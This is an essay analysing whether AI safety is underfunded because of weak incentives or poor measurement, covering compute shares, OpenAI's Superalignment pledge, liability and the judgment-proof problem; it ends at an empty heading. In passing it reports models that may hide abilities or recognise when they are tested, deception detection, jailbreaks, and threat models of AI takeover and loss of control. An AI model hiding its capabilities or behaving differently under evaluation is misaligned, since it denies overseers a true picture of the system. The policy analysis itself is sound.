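# Why AI safety may be underfunded: missing incentives or missing measurement

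## What counts as AI safety investment, and the two explanations for too little of it

AI safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that companies, governments and charities spend on finding, preventing or limiting harm from AI systems. Much of this spending happens inside frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Many researchers and officials think the total is too small, but they disagree about why.

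A developer that could spend another $100 million on safety next year might decide against it for either or both of two reasons. The incentive explanation is that the spending may be unprofitable, because it would mostly prevent harm to other people and customers would not pay enough extra to make up the difference. The measurement explanation is that the developer's managers might gladly pay for a safer model, but nobody can tell them how safe the present one is or how much safer $100 million would make it.

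### What the money pays for

Alignment research is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Safety evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or tends to behave harmfully. Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also pay to monitor models in use and to protect model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief could use them to run the model. Developers also pay for assurance, which is independent checking of their safety claims by audit, testing or certification.

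Much of a developer's investment in safety is computing time that it could have used for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer's chips as shared among three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. While a chip runs safety experiments, it earns no revenue and does not bring the next model closer. The developer could therefore invest the extra $100 million without spending new cash, by letting paying customers wait or finishing the next model later. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026).

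### Where safety ends and product quality begins

Any figure for AI safety investment depends on what counts as safety work, which people dispute because much of that work also helps sell the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This reduces abusive or reckless answers, and it also makes the model follow instructions, which is what customers pay for. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its research on safety and on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) has both public benefit and commercial value, and gave this as its reason for keeping the work inside the company. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call the problem safety-capability entanglement and note that it runs in both directions,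 since some safety measures require advanced capabilities. Tan suggested in May 2026 that developers probably have alignment science they can never publish because it is too close to their trade secrets about training. If that guess is right, counting published papers will miss some of the safety work.

Researchers define AI safety research more or less broadly depending on their purpose. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted technical and policy research on models both before and after release. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. An earlier count by other researchers included only technical work done before release, so a study of how a released chatbot misleads patients would be in the 2025 count but not the earlier one.

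Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into capabilities. They therefore count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, call a perfect classification infeasible. They would rather mislabel harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, since companies may reframe their projects to fit the definition. Defining capabilities work this broadly is sensible for slowing AI progress, but it would lead to an underestimate of safety investment because it would exclude much alignment research.

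Judging whether society gets enough safety requires the wider definition, which counts work that prevents harm even if it also sells subscriptions. Under this definition, however, a developer's total safety investment can look adequate when nearly all of it goes into work that pays for itself. If weak incentives cause the underinvestment, the shortage should be worst in work that brings in no revenue, such as the search for rare and catastrophic behaviour that ordinary customers will never encounter.

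### How much would be enough

Whether a developer spends too little on safety depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending an extra $100 million on safety would prevent $300 million of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Society would gain $200 million. But if only $60 million of the benefit reached the developer, through avoided lawsuits and new customers, the developer would lose $40 million, and a board that answers to shareholders would have a reason to refuse.

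Let H(s) be the expected harm to everyone combined when the developer spends s on safety, and let k be the fraction of any prevented harm that comes back to the developer. With diminishing returns, spending is socially optimal when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm, or −H′(s) = 1. Underinvestment is spending below that level. Spending is privately optimal, meaning it maximises the developer's profit, when −kH′(s) = 1. With k at 0.2, as in the example, the developer stops while another dollar would still prevent five dollars of harm.

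Several things can hold k down. One is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. When a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the harm falls on the classmate, who had no part in the sale. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses sexual images made without consent as an example of a cost missing from the developer's accounts.

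Customers, by contrast, can pay to avoid harm to themselves. Their willingness to pay is the most they would give up, in price or performance, for a safer product. A hospital might accept a chatbot that costs 5% more, or declines more questions, if it made fewer mistakes about drug doses. But the developer can charge more for safety only if the hospital believes the chatbot is safer. Information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not, makes this harder. For example, the developer may have seen its model fail internal tests that the hospital has not seen.

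Published safety research, such as a method for catching a model that deceives its testers, is a public good. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can be shut out. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety for this reason. Each company bears the cost of its own safety work while the benefits spread to all, so each is tempted to free-ride by waiting for somebody else to pay. The argument is strongest for published research. The unpublished alignment science that Tan has in mind would be a club good, meaning that many people could use it but its owner can exclude outsiders and profit from it.

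The fraction k can fall below one even when every injured party is a paying customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. Accidents cost these firms money through lost reputation or penalties, and more safety training reduces accidents by a known amount. The provider negotiates an access fee with each firm, but through that fee it captures only part of what the firm gains from a safer model. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry's profits or for welfare in that market. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so competition does not always reduce safety.

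Tsoy left catastrophic risks out of the model, which limits its use for studying the harms that worry many safety researchers most. The model is still useful here because the provider may do too little safety training even though everyone knows what a given amount will achieve.

### The two explanations, stated precisely

The incentive explanation is that safety spending is low because those who decide on it bear too little of the harm and earn too little by preventing it. In the terms used above, k is too small. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early version in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that market incentives, liability law and regulation give companies in most industries reasons to develop their products responsibly, and that these reasons appear to be weaker for AI companies. Competition could weaken them further, and a recent model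 of racing firms supports this worry, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Companies may underinvest in safety even if they want less risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield believed that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to the social optimum, and saw the difficulty as a collective action problem.

According to the measurement explanation, safety spending is low because nobody can reliably tell how safe a system is or how much a given effort improves its safety. Here the problem is in H. A developer might care about every dollar of harm and still have no usable estimate of how much harm the next $100 million of safety spending would prevent.

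Missing measurement is an incomplete explanation, because uncertainty about what safety work achieves does not by itself lead to low spending. If a developer thinks it equally likely that the $100 million would prevent nothing or $600 million of harm, the average is still $300 million, and a frightened developer might well spend more than it should. The explanation also needs a reason why uncertainty would reduce spending. Managers with a fixed budget may favour projects whose results they can see, such as a new product feature, which can increase sales within weeks. Customers also have little reason to pay extra for a quality they cannot check.

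The same finding will often fit both explanations. Strauss and colleagues report that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial settings, and they attribute much of this to commercial incentives. But the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outside researchers lack the usage logs and incident reports that such studies need, so the universities' low figure may be due more to a lack of access than a lack of motive.

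### Three meanings of "missing measurement"

People who complain that nobody can measure safety may mean different things. One is that the developer does not know how safe its own model is. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its assessment was limited partly because its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, and might recognise that they were being tested more often than it thought.

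The company also raised its rating of the risk from its models to "low", from "very low" in February, because the February assessment had overlooked the platforms on which people give feedback on its models, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is weaker support for the measurement explanation than it may seem, because Anthropic had left out part of its own operations, and a few more weeks of staff time might have caught the omission without any advance in the science of testing.

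A second complaint is that the buyer cannot verify what the developer knows. Strauss and colleagues describe how developers alone hold their internal test results, safety incident records and usage logs. Bengio and colleagues treat this problem as separate from the gaps in scientific understanding, and one that would remain if researchers closed those gaps. A developer with a safer model cannot prove it, and a rival with a worse model can make the same claims, so neither earns a premium. In this case, missing measurement weakens incentives by lowering k.

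The remaining complaint is that nobody knows which safety work is effective. The essay *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that safety charities can easily drift into work with no effect on the real world, because measurement is hard and feedback is rare, whereas a business hears from its customers quickly. Customers do respond quickly, but they report whether they like the product, which is a poor guide to whether it endangers anyone else.

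Some safety work can be measured against a clear standard. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting such tricks. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success and warned that progress might be hard to predict, but it had a clear comparison for judging the result. It completed the goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Work against rarer and less visible dangers has no such comparison. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas manufacturers in mature safety-critical industries often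 have to provide such assurance.

These problems can occur separately. A developer may understand its model thoroughly but have no way to convince a buyer of what it knows. Or it may know from repeated incidents that a model is unsafe but not know which repair would help. If extra safety work would achieve little because nobody knows which work is effective, another dollar spent on it may prevent less than a dollar of harm. General safety spending may then not be too low, and the shortfall would instead be in research on how to tell which safety work succeeds.

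### Why the diagnosis matters

If the problem is missing incentives, the remedy is to make harm more expensive for developers or safety more profitable. Liability law can make developers pay for the damage their systems cause, and regulation can set a minimum standard for safety. Governments can also give developers a commercial reason to get outside audits by refusing to buy models without one. If the problem is missing measurement, the money should go into research on testing and into standards that make different developers' results comparable.

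Either remedy can fail if the diagnosis is wrong. A legal minimum for safety is of little use unless an inspector can tell whether an AI model meets it. In Tsoy's model, where safety is known, minimum levels raise safety investment, although strict ones cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Where safety is hard to see, pressure may lead to the wrong measures. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, argues that a developer under outside pressure will aim to satisfy the outsiders, and that the measures it takes to do so may do little to reduce risk. Better tests could also achieve little if nobody has a reason to act on the results. Bengio and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to persist even when evidence is available.

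Redwood Research similarly says a safety advocate can either find methods that provide more safety for each bit of usefulness lost or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness. These options match the two explanations only loosely, because a developer who shares the advocate's values but doubted the risk may give up more usefulness after seeing evidence of danger.

Donors face the same choice. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that commercial incentives determine how much AI companies will spend on safety. Outside work that resembles what the companies already do would then barely change the overall level of safety, while policy advocacy or more ambitious research could change it more. A donor who thinks that knowledge is the bottleneck would instead pay for a better test, hoping that every later dollar of safety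 spending achieves more.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses progress on the technical problems of safety separately from progress towards making safety a universal practice backed by law. The company has supported state laws that make developers publicly describe their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need to do more. Disclosure can narrow the gap between what a developer knows and what its customers know, but bystanders still bear the cost of any harm unless the law shifts it to the developer.

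## What is spent on AI safety, and how anyone could tell it is too little

There is no reliable total for AI safety investment. The public evidence consists of one company's estimate for a single week, a disputed pledge by another, some counts of papers and the budgets of a few grant programmes. Proposals for the right amount vary widely, mainly because people disagree about how large the danger is and how much safety work reduces it.

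### Anthropic's 6%

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company published it on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. The paper proposes that every frontier developer measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well people and monitoring software oversee AI agents, and how the developer divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included compute partly because it is one of the easier inputs to verify.

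The 6% is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development compute that went to safety from 13 to 20 July. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate because it excludes work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as a separate block of compute that runs the company's safety classifiers. For example, a training run that made a model both more honest and better at following instructions would not count toward the 6%.

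In a made-up example of a compute disclosure, Dean and Larsen give 4% of a developer's total compute to safeguard classifiers and another 4% to research that does not advance capabilities. If Anthropic's proportions were similar, counting the classifiers would roughly double its safety compute.

Anthropic also warned that compute is a poor measure of effort, because safety research usually needs much less of it than training a frontier model does. A team that spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception costs a lot in salaries but uses almost no compute. The share of staff working on safety could be well above 6%, but it can't be calculated from the compute figure.

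Press accounts disagree about what a second number in the disclosure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes took it to be the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind, not only safety. IT之家 and a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), took it to be the safety share within AI-driven research. The second reading is more likely, since two detailed accounts in different languages agree on it within a day of publication. It would mean that safety's share of AI-led research is twice its share of research overall.

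A single week cannot show a trend. A large training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and one that ended the week before would have raised it. Outsiders also cannot yet check the estimate. Park explains that this would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions and let someone else rerun its classification on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

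### From a share of compute to a sum of money

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which opened its finances to outsiders for the first time. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty allows the directors to spend on safety even when this reduces profit, but it does not set an amount.

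Company accounts are a poor source for how much is spent on AI safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not to break it down by purpose. The salaries of an engineer who makes a model harder to jailbreak and one who makes it better at writing code can appear in the same line.

The filing is more informative about compute. Gan used it to calibrate a model of compute allocation, and calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending. The rest went to research, internal use and anything else that brought in no direct revenue. If research took two thirds of all compute, 6% of research compute would be 4% of the total. Gan also finds that the company's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that rate, if safety's share stayed constant,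 spending on safety compute would quadruple in a year.

In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. It also reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply, so chips used for safety would usually have been used for something else.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge and the silence elsewhere

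In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. This was the most specific promise any frontier developer had made about safety spending.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the whole pledge would equal 1.25% of the company's mid-2027 total, and OpenAI could spread it over those four years.

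Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. That summer OpenAI told US senators that it was still honouring the commitment and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company. But the original announcement introduced the team and the compute together, and many readers understood the compute to be for the team.

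OpenAI did not publish figures on its compute use, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept the broader version of its promise. The episode mostly supports the incentive explanation, because the team knew what it wanted to do with the chips but had to compete for them with work that brought in revenue. OpenAI's managers may also have doubted that the team's experiments would achieve much, but the public record does not show how much any such doubt influenced them.

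Outsiders know less about the other developers. Park notes that, before Anthropic's disclosure, people outside a frontier developer could not confirm what resources went into safety research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Outsiders could then use the same definitions to compare Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers with Anthropic. For now, comparisons have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

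### Counting papers

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on the website fi-le.net, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, used each title to assign probabilities to the topics safety, capabilities and other. The author counted a publication as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

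Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author had expected Anthropic to do better, given its reputation, and concluded that the reputation dated mostly from around 2023.

The trends are weak evidence about spending. A paper's title may not show what it is about, and a short blog post counts as much as a year of work by twenty people. The author points out that Anthropic's safety work may not have shrunk, because the staff who build products such as its coding tool may have begun to publish more. DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers, while the other two companies' figures come from their blogs, which are more selective, so the levels are hard to compare. The analysis also leaves out Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, partly because their publications are not listed as neatly.

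Safety and reliability papers made up about 12.5% of the larger sample that Strauss and colleagues collected. That sample includes universities, so the figure is not an estimate of company spending. They also found that company research had become more concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, had declined.

The gap between this 12.5% and Anthropic's 6% may mean that safety research needs little compute, but the two figures differ in definition, organisation and date. Companies also have a reason to publish a larger fraction of their safety work than of their capabilities work, because a paper on a new training method would help rivals, while a paper on safety improves the company's reputation. If so, paper counts would overstate safety's share of research. The unpublished alignment science that Tan suspects exists would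 make them understate it.

### Outside funders

Governments and charities pay for safety research that developers don't do, and they disclose more about how much they grant. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others. It had also made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, so the average grant was at most £450,000.

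Grant rounds can show whether good projects are going unfunded, which company budgets cannot, because a funder sees the projects it turns down. If reviewers rated many rejected proposals as highly as the funded ones, more money would buy more good research. If quality dropped sharply below the cut-off, the shortage would be in people and ideas. The number of applications alone is not enough to tell which is true. A fund with ten times as many applicants as it can support may have rejected excellent work, or it may have attracted people who relabelled old proposals as alignment research.

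### The value of avoiding a small chance of disaster

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones approached the question from society's point of view, starting with what people already pay to avoid dying. American government agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, which means that a group of people would together pay about $10 million for safety measures expected to prevent one death among them. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person.

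Whether society should spend anything like that depends on how much risk the money would remove. In the simplest version of the model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The probability of catastrophe, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV,

where u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of being alive afterwards and β discounts the future. The best choice is the point at which the last dollar is worth as much in safety as in consumption:

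−δ′(x) · βV = u′(c).

This is society's condition for enough safety from the previous section, with lives converted into money. To see what it implies, let L be βV/u′(c), the value of a statistical life in dollars, and let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The condition then becomes

x = η · δ · L.

Suppose the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year and L is $10 million. If η is 0.5, each person should spend $5,000 a year, or about 6% of American output per head. If η is 0.02, the right amount is $200 a year. The case for a large budget therefore depends as much on η as on the risk, and according to the measurement explanation, nobody can measure η.

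Jones tried many combinations of assumptions and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would often be justified, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up roughly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The pandemic is an imperfect precedent, because epidemiologists could count deaths each week and see whether the restrictions were reducing them.

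### A third of the budget, or a cap on capabilities

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers proposed a simpler rule in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The rule would have required a large change, but it is based on a judgement that safety deserves resources comparable to those for capabilities, rather than on a calculation like Jones's.

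Anthropic's 6% is well short of a third, but the two figures measure different things. The 2024 proposal concerns budgets, including salaries, and covers ethical use as well as safety. A developer could meet it while using far less than a third of its compute for these purposes, or appear to meet it by relabelling product work.

Several proposals in 2026 concern compute instead of money because they are meant to slow the development of more capable models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out ideas for doing this through American regulation. It was a response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace. According to Gan, the group has also suggested minimum shares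 of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

Dean and Larsen suggest capping capabilities work at 15% of compute, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year if it began in January 2027. In one of their illustrations, which is less strict, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Safeguard classifiers and research that does not advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%, so the developer would still spend far less than a third of its compute on safety. Dean and Larsen think the extra year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use it to arrange stronger regulation.

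Someone would have to check compliance with any minimum or maximum share. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every computing job and auditors verify the totals. Each company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those it claims do not advance capabilities. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even when a company is trying to cheat. If this means six percentage points of total compute, the error would be tolerable for a cap on capabilities work but a serious problem for a minimum safety share, because it could be as large as everything Anthropic now classes as safety research.

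Westover and Sheffield also think the exemption for safety work may be hard to enforce. They want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to make models safer, but would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if regulators could not apply it reliably. A developer would then have to fit its safety research under the same limit as its capabilities research.

### Who should give up the compute

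More compute for safety research must come from customers or from capabilities research. Gan built a model to compare these two sources. It follows one developer for 18 months, from the point at which AI can do a programmer's job to the point at which it outperforms the best human experts. At the start, capabilities research has 50% of the compute, customers have 45% and safety research has 5%. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but will let customers lose only a limited amount of service.

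The monthly danger grows as models become more capable. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S), so knowledge gained early protects more of the period. If Λ is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−Λ). Gan took the starting probability, 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and also ran the model at 25%. The results depend on these assumed probabilities.

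Extra safety compute has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the original rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the developer learns from watching its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so the rate of learning relative to the start is

½ + ½ √(safety share / 5%).

Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and tripling it to 15% speeds up learning by a little over a third.

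In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If the developer takes a constant fraction of chips from customers throughout, customers' share of the chips falls from 45% to 35% and the safety share rises to nearly 15%. Concentrating the safety work early in the period works better, reducing the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case.

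Taking the chips from capabilities research also delays each new level of capability, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it. But the developer spends longer at each dangerous level, which cancels part of the gain. Overall, Gan finds that a unit of compute taken from capabilities research reduces the danger by 25% more than one taken from customers. However, taking it from research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available once the research is finished.

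The better source therefore depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use. If they could use all of them immediately, taking compute from customers removes more danger per unit of service lost than taking it from capabilities research (0.084 versus 0.062). If they could use none of them, capabilities research is the better source, at 0.111. The better source changes when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute after the research ends.

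It also changes if capabilities research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. On that basis, Anthropic should move chips away from capabilities research, even if customers could use every chip that the research eventually frees.

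Gan finds that a regulator who must fix the shares before learning how productive safety research is loses little compared with one who knows in advance, as long as the safety work does not also advance capabilities. This bears directly on the measurement explanation, because uncertainty about the returns would then be a weak reason to delay a minimum share. But the result holds only for the range of technologies that Gan tested, and the main calibration assumes that safety research is fairly productive. It is based on a judgement that a 12-month pause at the beginning, with safety work continuing at its usual share, would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Someone who thinks that current safety research achieves almost nothing would reject that judgement.

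### The case that spending is adequate

People who think developers already spend enough on safety can accept Jones's formula and dispute the numbers. If the risk of catastrophe is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the justified budget is a thousand times smaller. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are guesses, because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor an established theory to base them on.

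This is a good objection to quoting Jones's 1% of GDP as though it were a measurement. It is a weaker defence of present spending, because a probability that nobody can estimate could be high or low. Showing that current spending is adequate also requires some view of the risk. The objection does not weaken the case for spending on harms that have already happened, such as fake sexual images, because investigators can count the victims.

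Another argument is that more money might not reduce the danger, even if the danger is large. Safety research needs people with unusual skills, and a sudden increase in funding could raise their salaries without producing much more research. It could also pull experienced researchers into supervising weak projects. In Jones's terms, η may be close to zero now. Even then, current spending might be too low, since training researchers and improving tests also cost money.

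Developers can also point to the mixed-purpose work that Anthropic's 6% figure excludes. If that work prevents most of the harm that anyone knows how to prevent, a low figure for dedicated safety research is less worrying, though this is little reassurance about rare dangers that do not affect sales.

### What input figures cannot show about causes

Even an accurate figure for safety spending would not show why spending was low. Suppose auditors confirmed that a developer used 4% of its compute for safety. They would report the same figure whether managers had rejected good projects as unprofitable or had offered more compute to safety researchers who could not say which experiments would reduce the risk.

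A falling safety share can also mislead. If a developer's safety compute doubles in a year while its total compute quadruples, the safety share halves. The safety team may still have received everything it asked for, so the smaller share does not show that the company cares less about safety. Whether the doubling was enough depends on how quickly the danger grew, which compute logs do not record.

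Decisions about additional spending are more useful evidence than total budgets. A developer's list of rejected safety proposals, with its reasons, would come closer to showing why safety may be underfunded. If safety teams regularly left compute unused, money would not be the main constraint. Money would matter more if they had to wait for chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did, but it would still be unclear whether managers refused requests because the work was unprofitable or because they doubted it would succeed.

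## The case that developers lack incentives

Supporters of the incentive explanation give several reasons why developers gain too little from investing in safety. A legal scholar writing on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that AI companies underinvest in safety largely because they could not pay for a catastrophe they caused, they are racing one another, and regulation lags behind the technology. Economists add that much of the harm falls on people outside the company, and that rivals can use a company's safety research without paying for it.

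### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose a criminal pays $200 a month for an AI coding agent and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The developer keeps the $200, the hospital pays for the repairs, and patients wait longer for their operations. If nobody makes the developer pay for this harm, it gains almost nothing from a safeguard that would have stopped the break-in, however much patients would benefit.

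The victims could sue, but they would usually have to show that the model made a difference, that the developer should be held liable for a criminal's choice, and that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Small losses are even harder to recover. If better-written scam messages cost a million people $50 each, the total loss is $50 million, but hardly any victims will hire a lawyer.

The Future of Life Institute wants frontier developers to be strictly liable for catastrophes, so that they would pay even if they had been careful. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model law that would do this. The institute argues that the law has always treated risks of this kind as abnormally dangerous.

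A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defends liability on more practical grounds, in reply to critics who think lawsuits cannot deal adequately with very large harms. It argues that regulators would struggle to tax AI risk directly because they cannot easily see how much each of a developer's actions adds to it. After an accident, however, investigators could probably trace the harm to a particular system and the companies behind it.

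Developers already have some reason to protect outsiders. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought the usual pressures from markets and law were weaker for AI companies but still present. Reputation matters too. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made sexual images of real people with it. xAI then restricted the feature. The company had lost access to two markets over harm to people who had bought nothing from it.

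But the images were public, and people knew which product had made them. If a model gives a terrorist one useful hint among many, investigators may never find out, in which case the developer's reputation will not suffer. Business customers may also demand safety, though mainly to protect themselves. Markets and law therefore give developers the strongest incentive to prevent harm that is visible and easy to trace, and the weakest incentive to prevent the rare, severe misuse that worries many safety researchers.

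### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

Even a perfect court cannot collect money that a company does not have. A power company with $100 million in assets has too little reason to worry about a nuclear accident that would cost billions. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation formally in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and a developer can make it 0.1 percentage points less likely by spending $0.7 billion. The developer is worth $500 billion, so that is the most it can lose. The spending is worth

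- to society: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- to the developer: 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion.

Society would gain a net $0.3 billion, but the developer would lose $0.2 billion, so it would have a financial reason to refuse. It would agree only if it had at least $700 billion to lose.

The gap widens as the possible disaster gets bigger. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If the $0.7 billion made a disaster of that size 0.1 percentage points less likely, it would be worth $16 billion to society but still only $0.5 billion to the developer. The developer would turn down a measure worth almost 23 times its cost to society. For a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which Lawfare puts at $125 billion, the developer could pay for all the damage, and the gap would disappear.

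The problem is therefore worst for smaller developers and larger disasters. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth several trillion dollars and would have a reason to pay for the measure in either of the first two cases. No company is big enough to have that reason in the case of human extinction. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem, because hardly anyone could be held to account afterwards. It proposes that developers pay the government in advance, through compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk.

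The kind of liability also matters. Suppose the $0.7 billion safety measure would reduce the probability of the $1 trillion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, the measure saves the developer only $0.5 billion, as before, so the developer doesn't pay for it. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regard the measure as reasonable care, paying for it removes the developer's entire 0.3% chance of losing $500 billion. That saves $1.5 billion on average, so the developer pays. But a negligence rule creates this incentive only if courts know which safety measures a careful developer would take.

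The Oxford post proposes that frontier developers share liability for any damage that one of them cannot cover. In the $1 trillion example, the others would pay the remaining $500 billion. The developer's own saving would still be $0.5 billion, but its rivals would save another $0.5 billion, so they would have a reason to press it to act or to help pay the cost. Compulsory liability insurance would also give insurers a financial stake in preventing damage.

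The calculation assumes that a developer cares only about money. But the people who control it could also die in a catastrophe, and they may care about strangers. Some of them are free to act on these concerns. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board. However, founders' control does not always favour caution, because a founder who expects a rival to build something more dangerous may decide that the safest course is to beat that rival.

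### Safety research that rivals can copy

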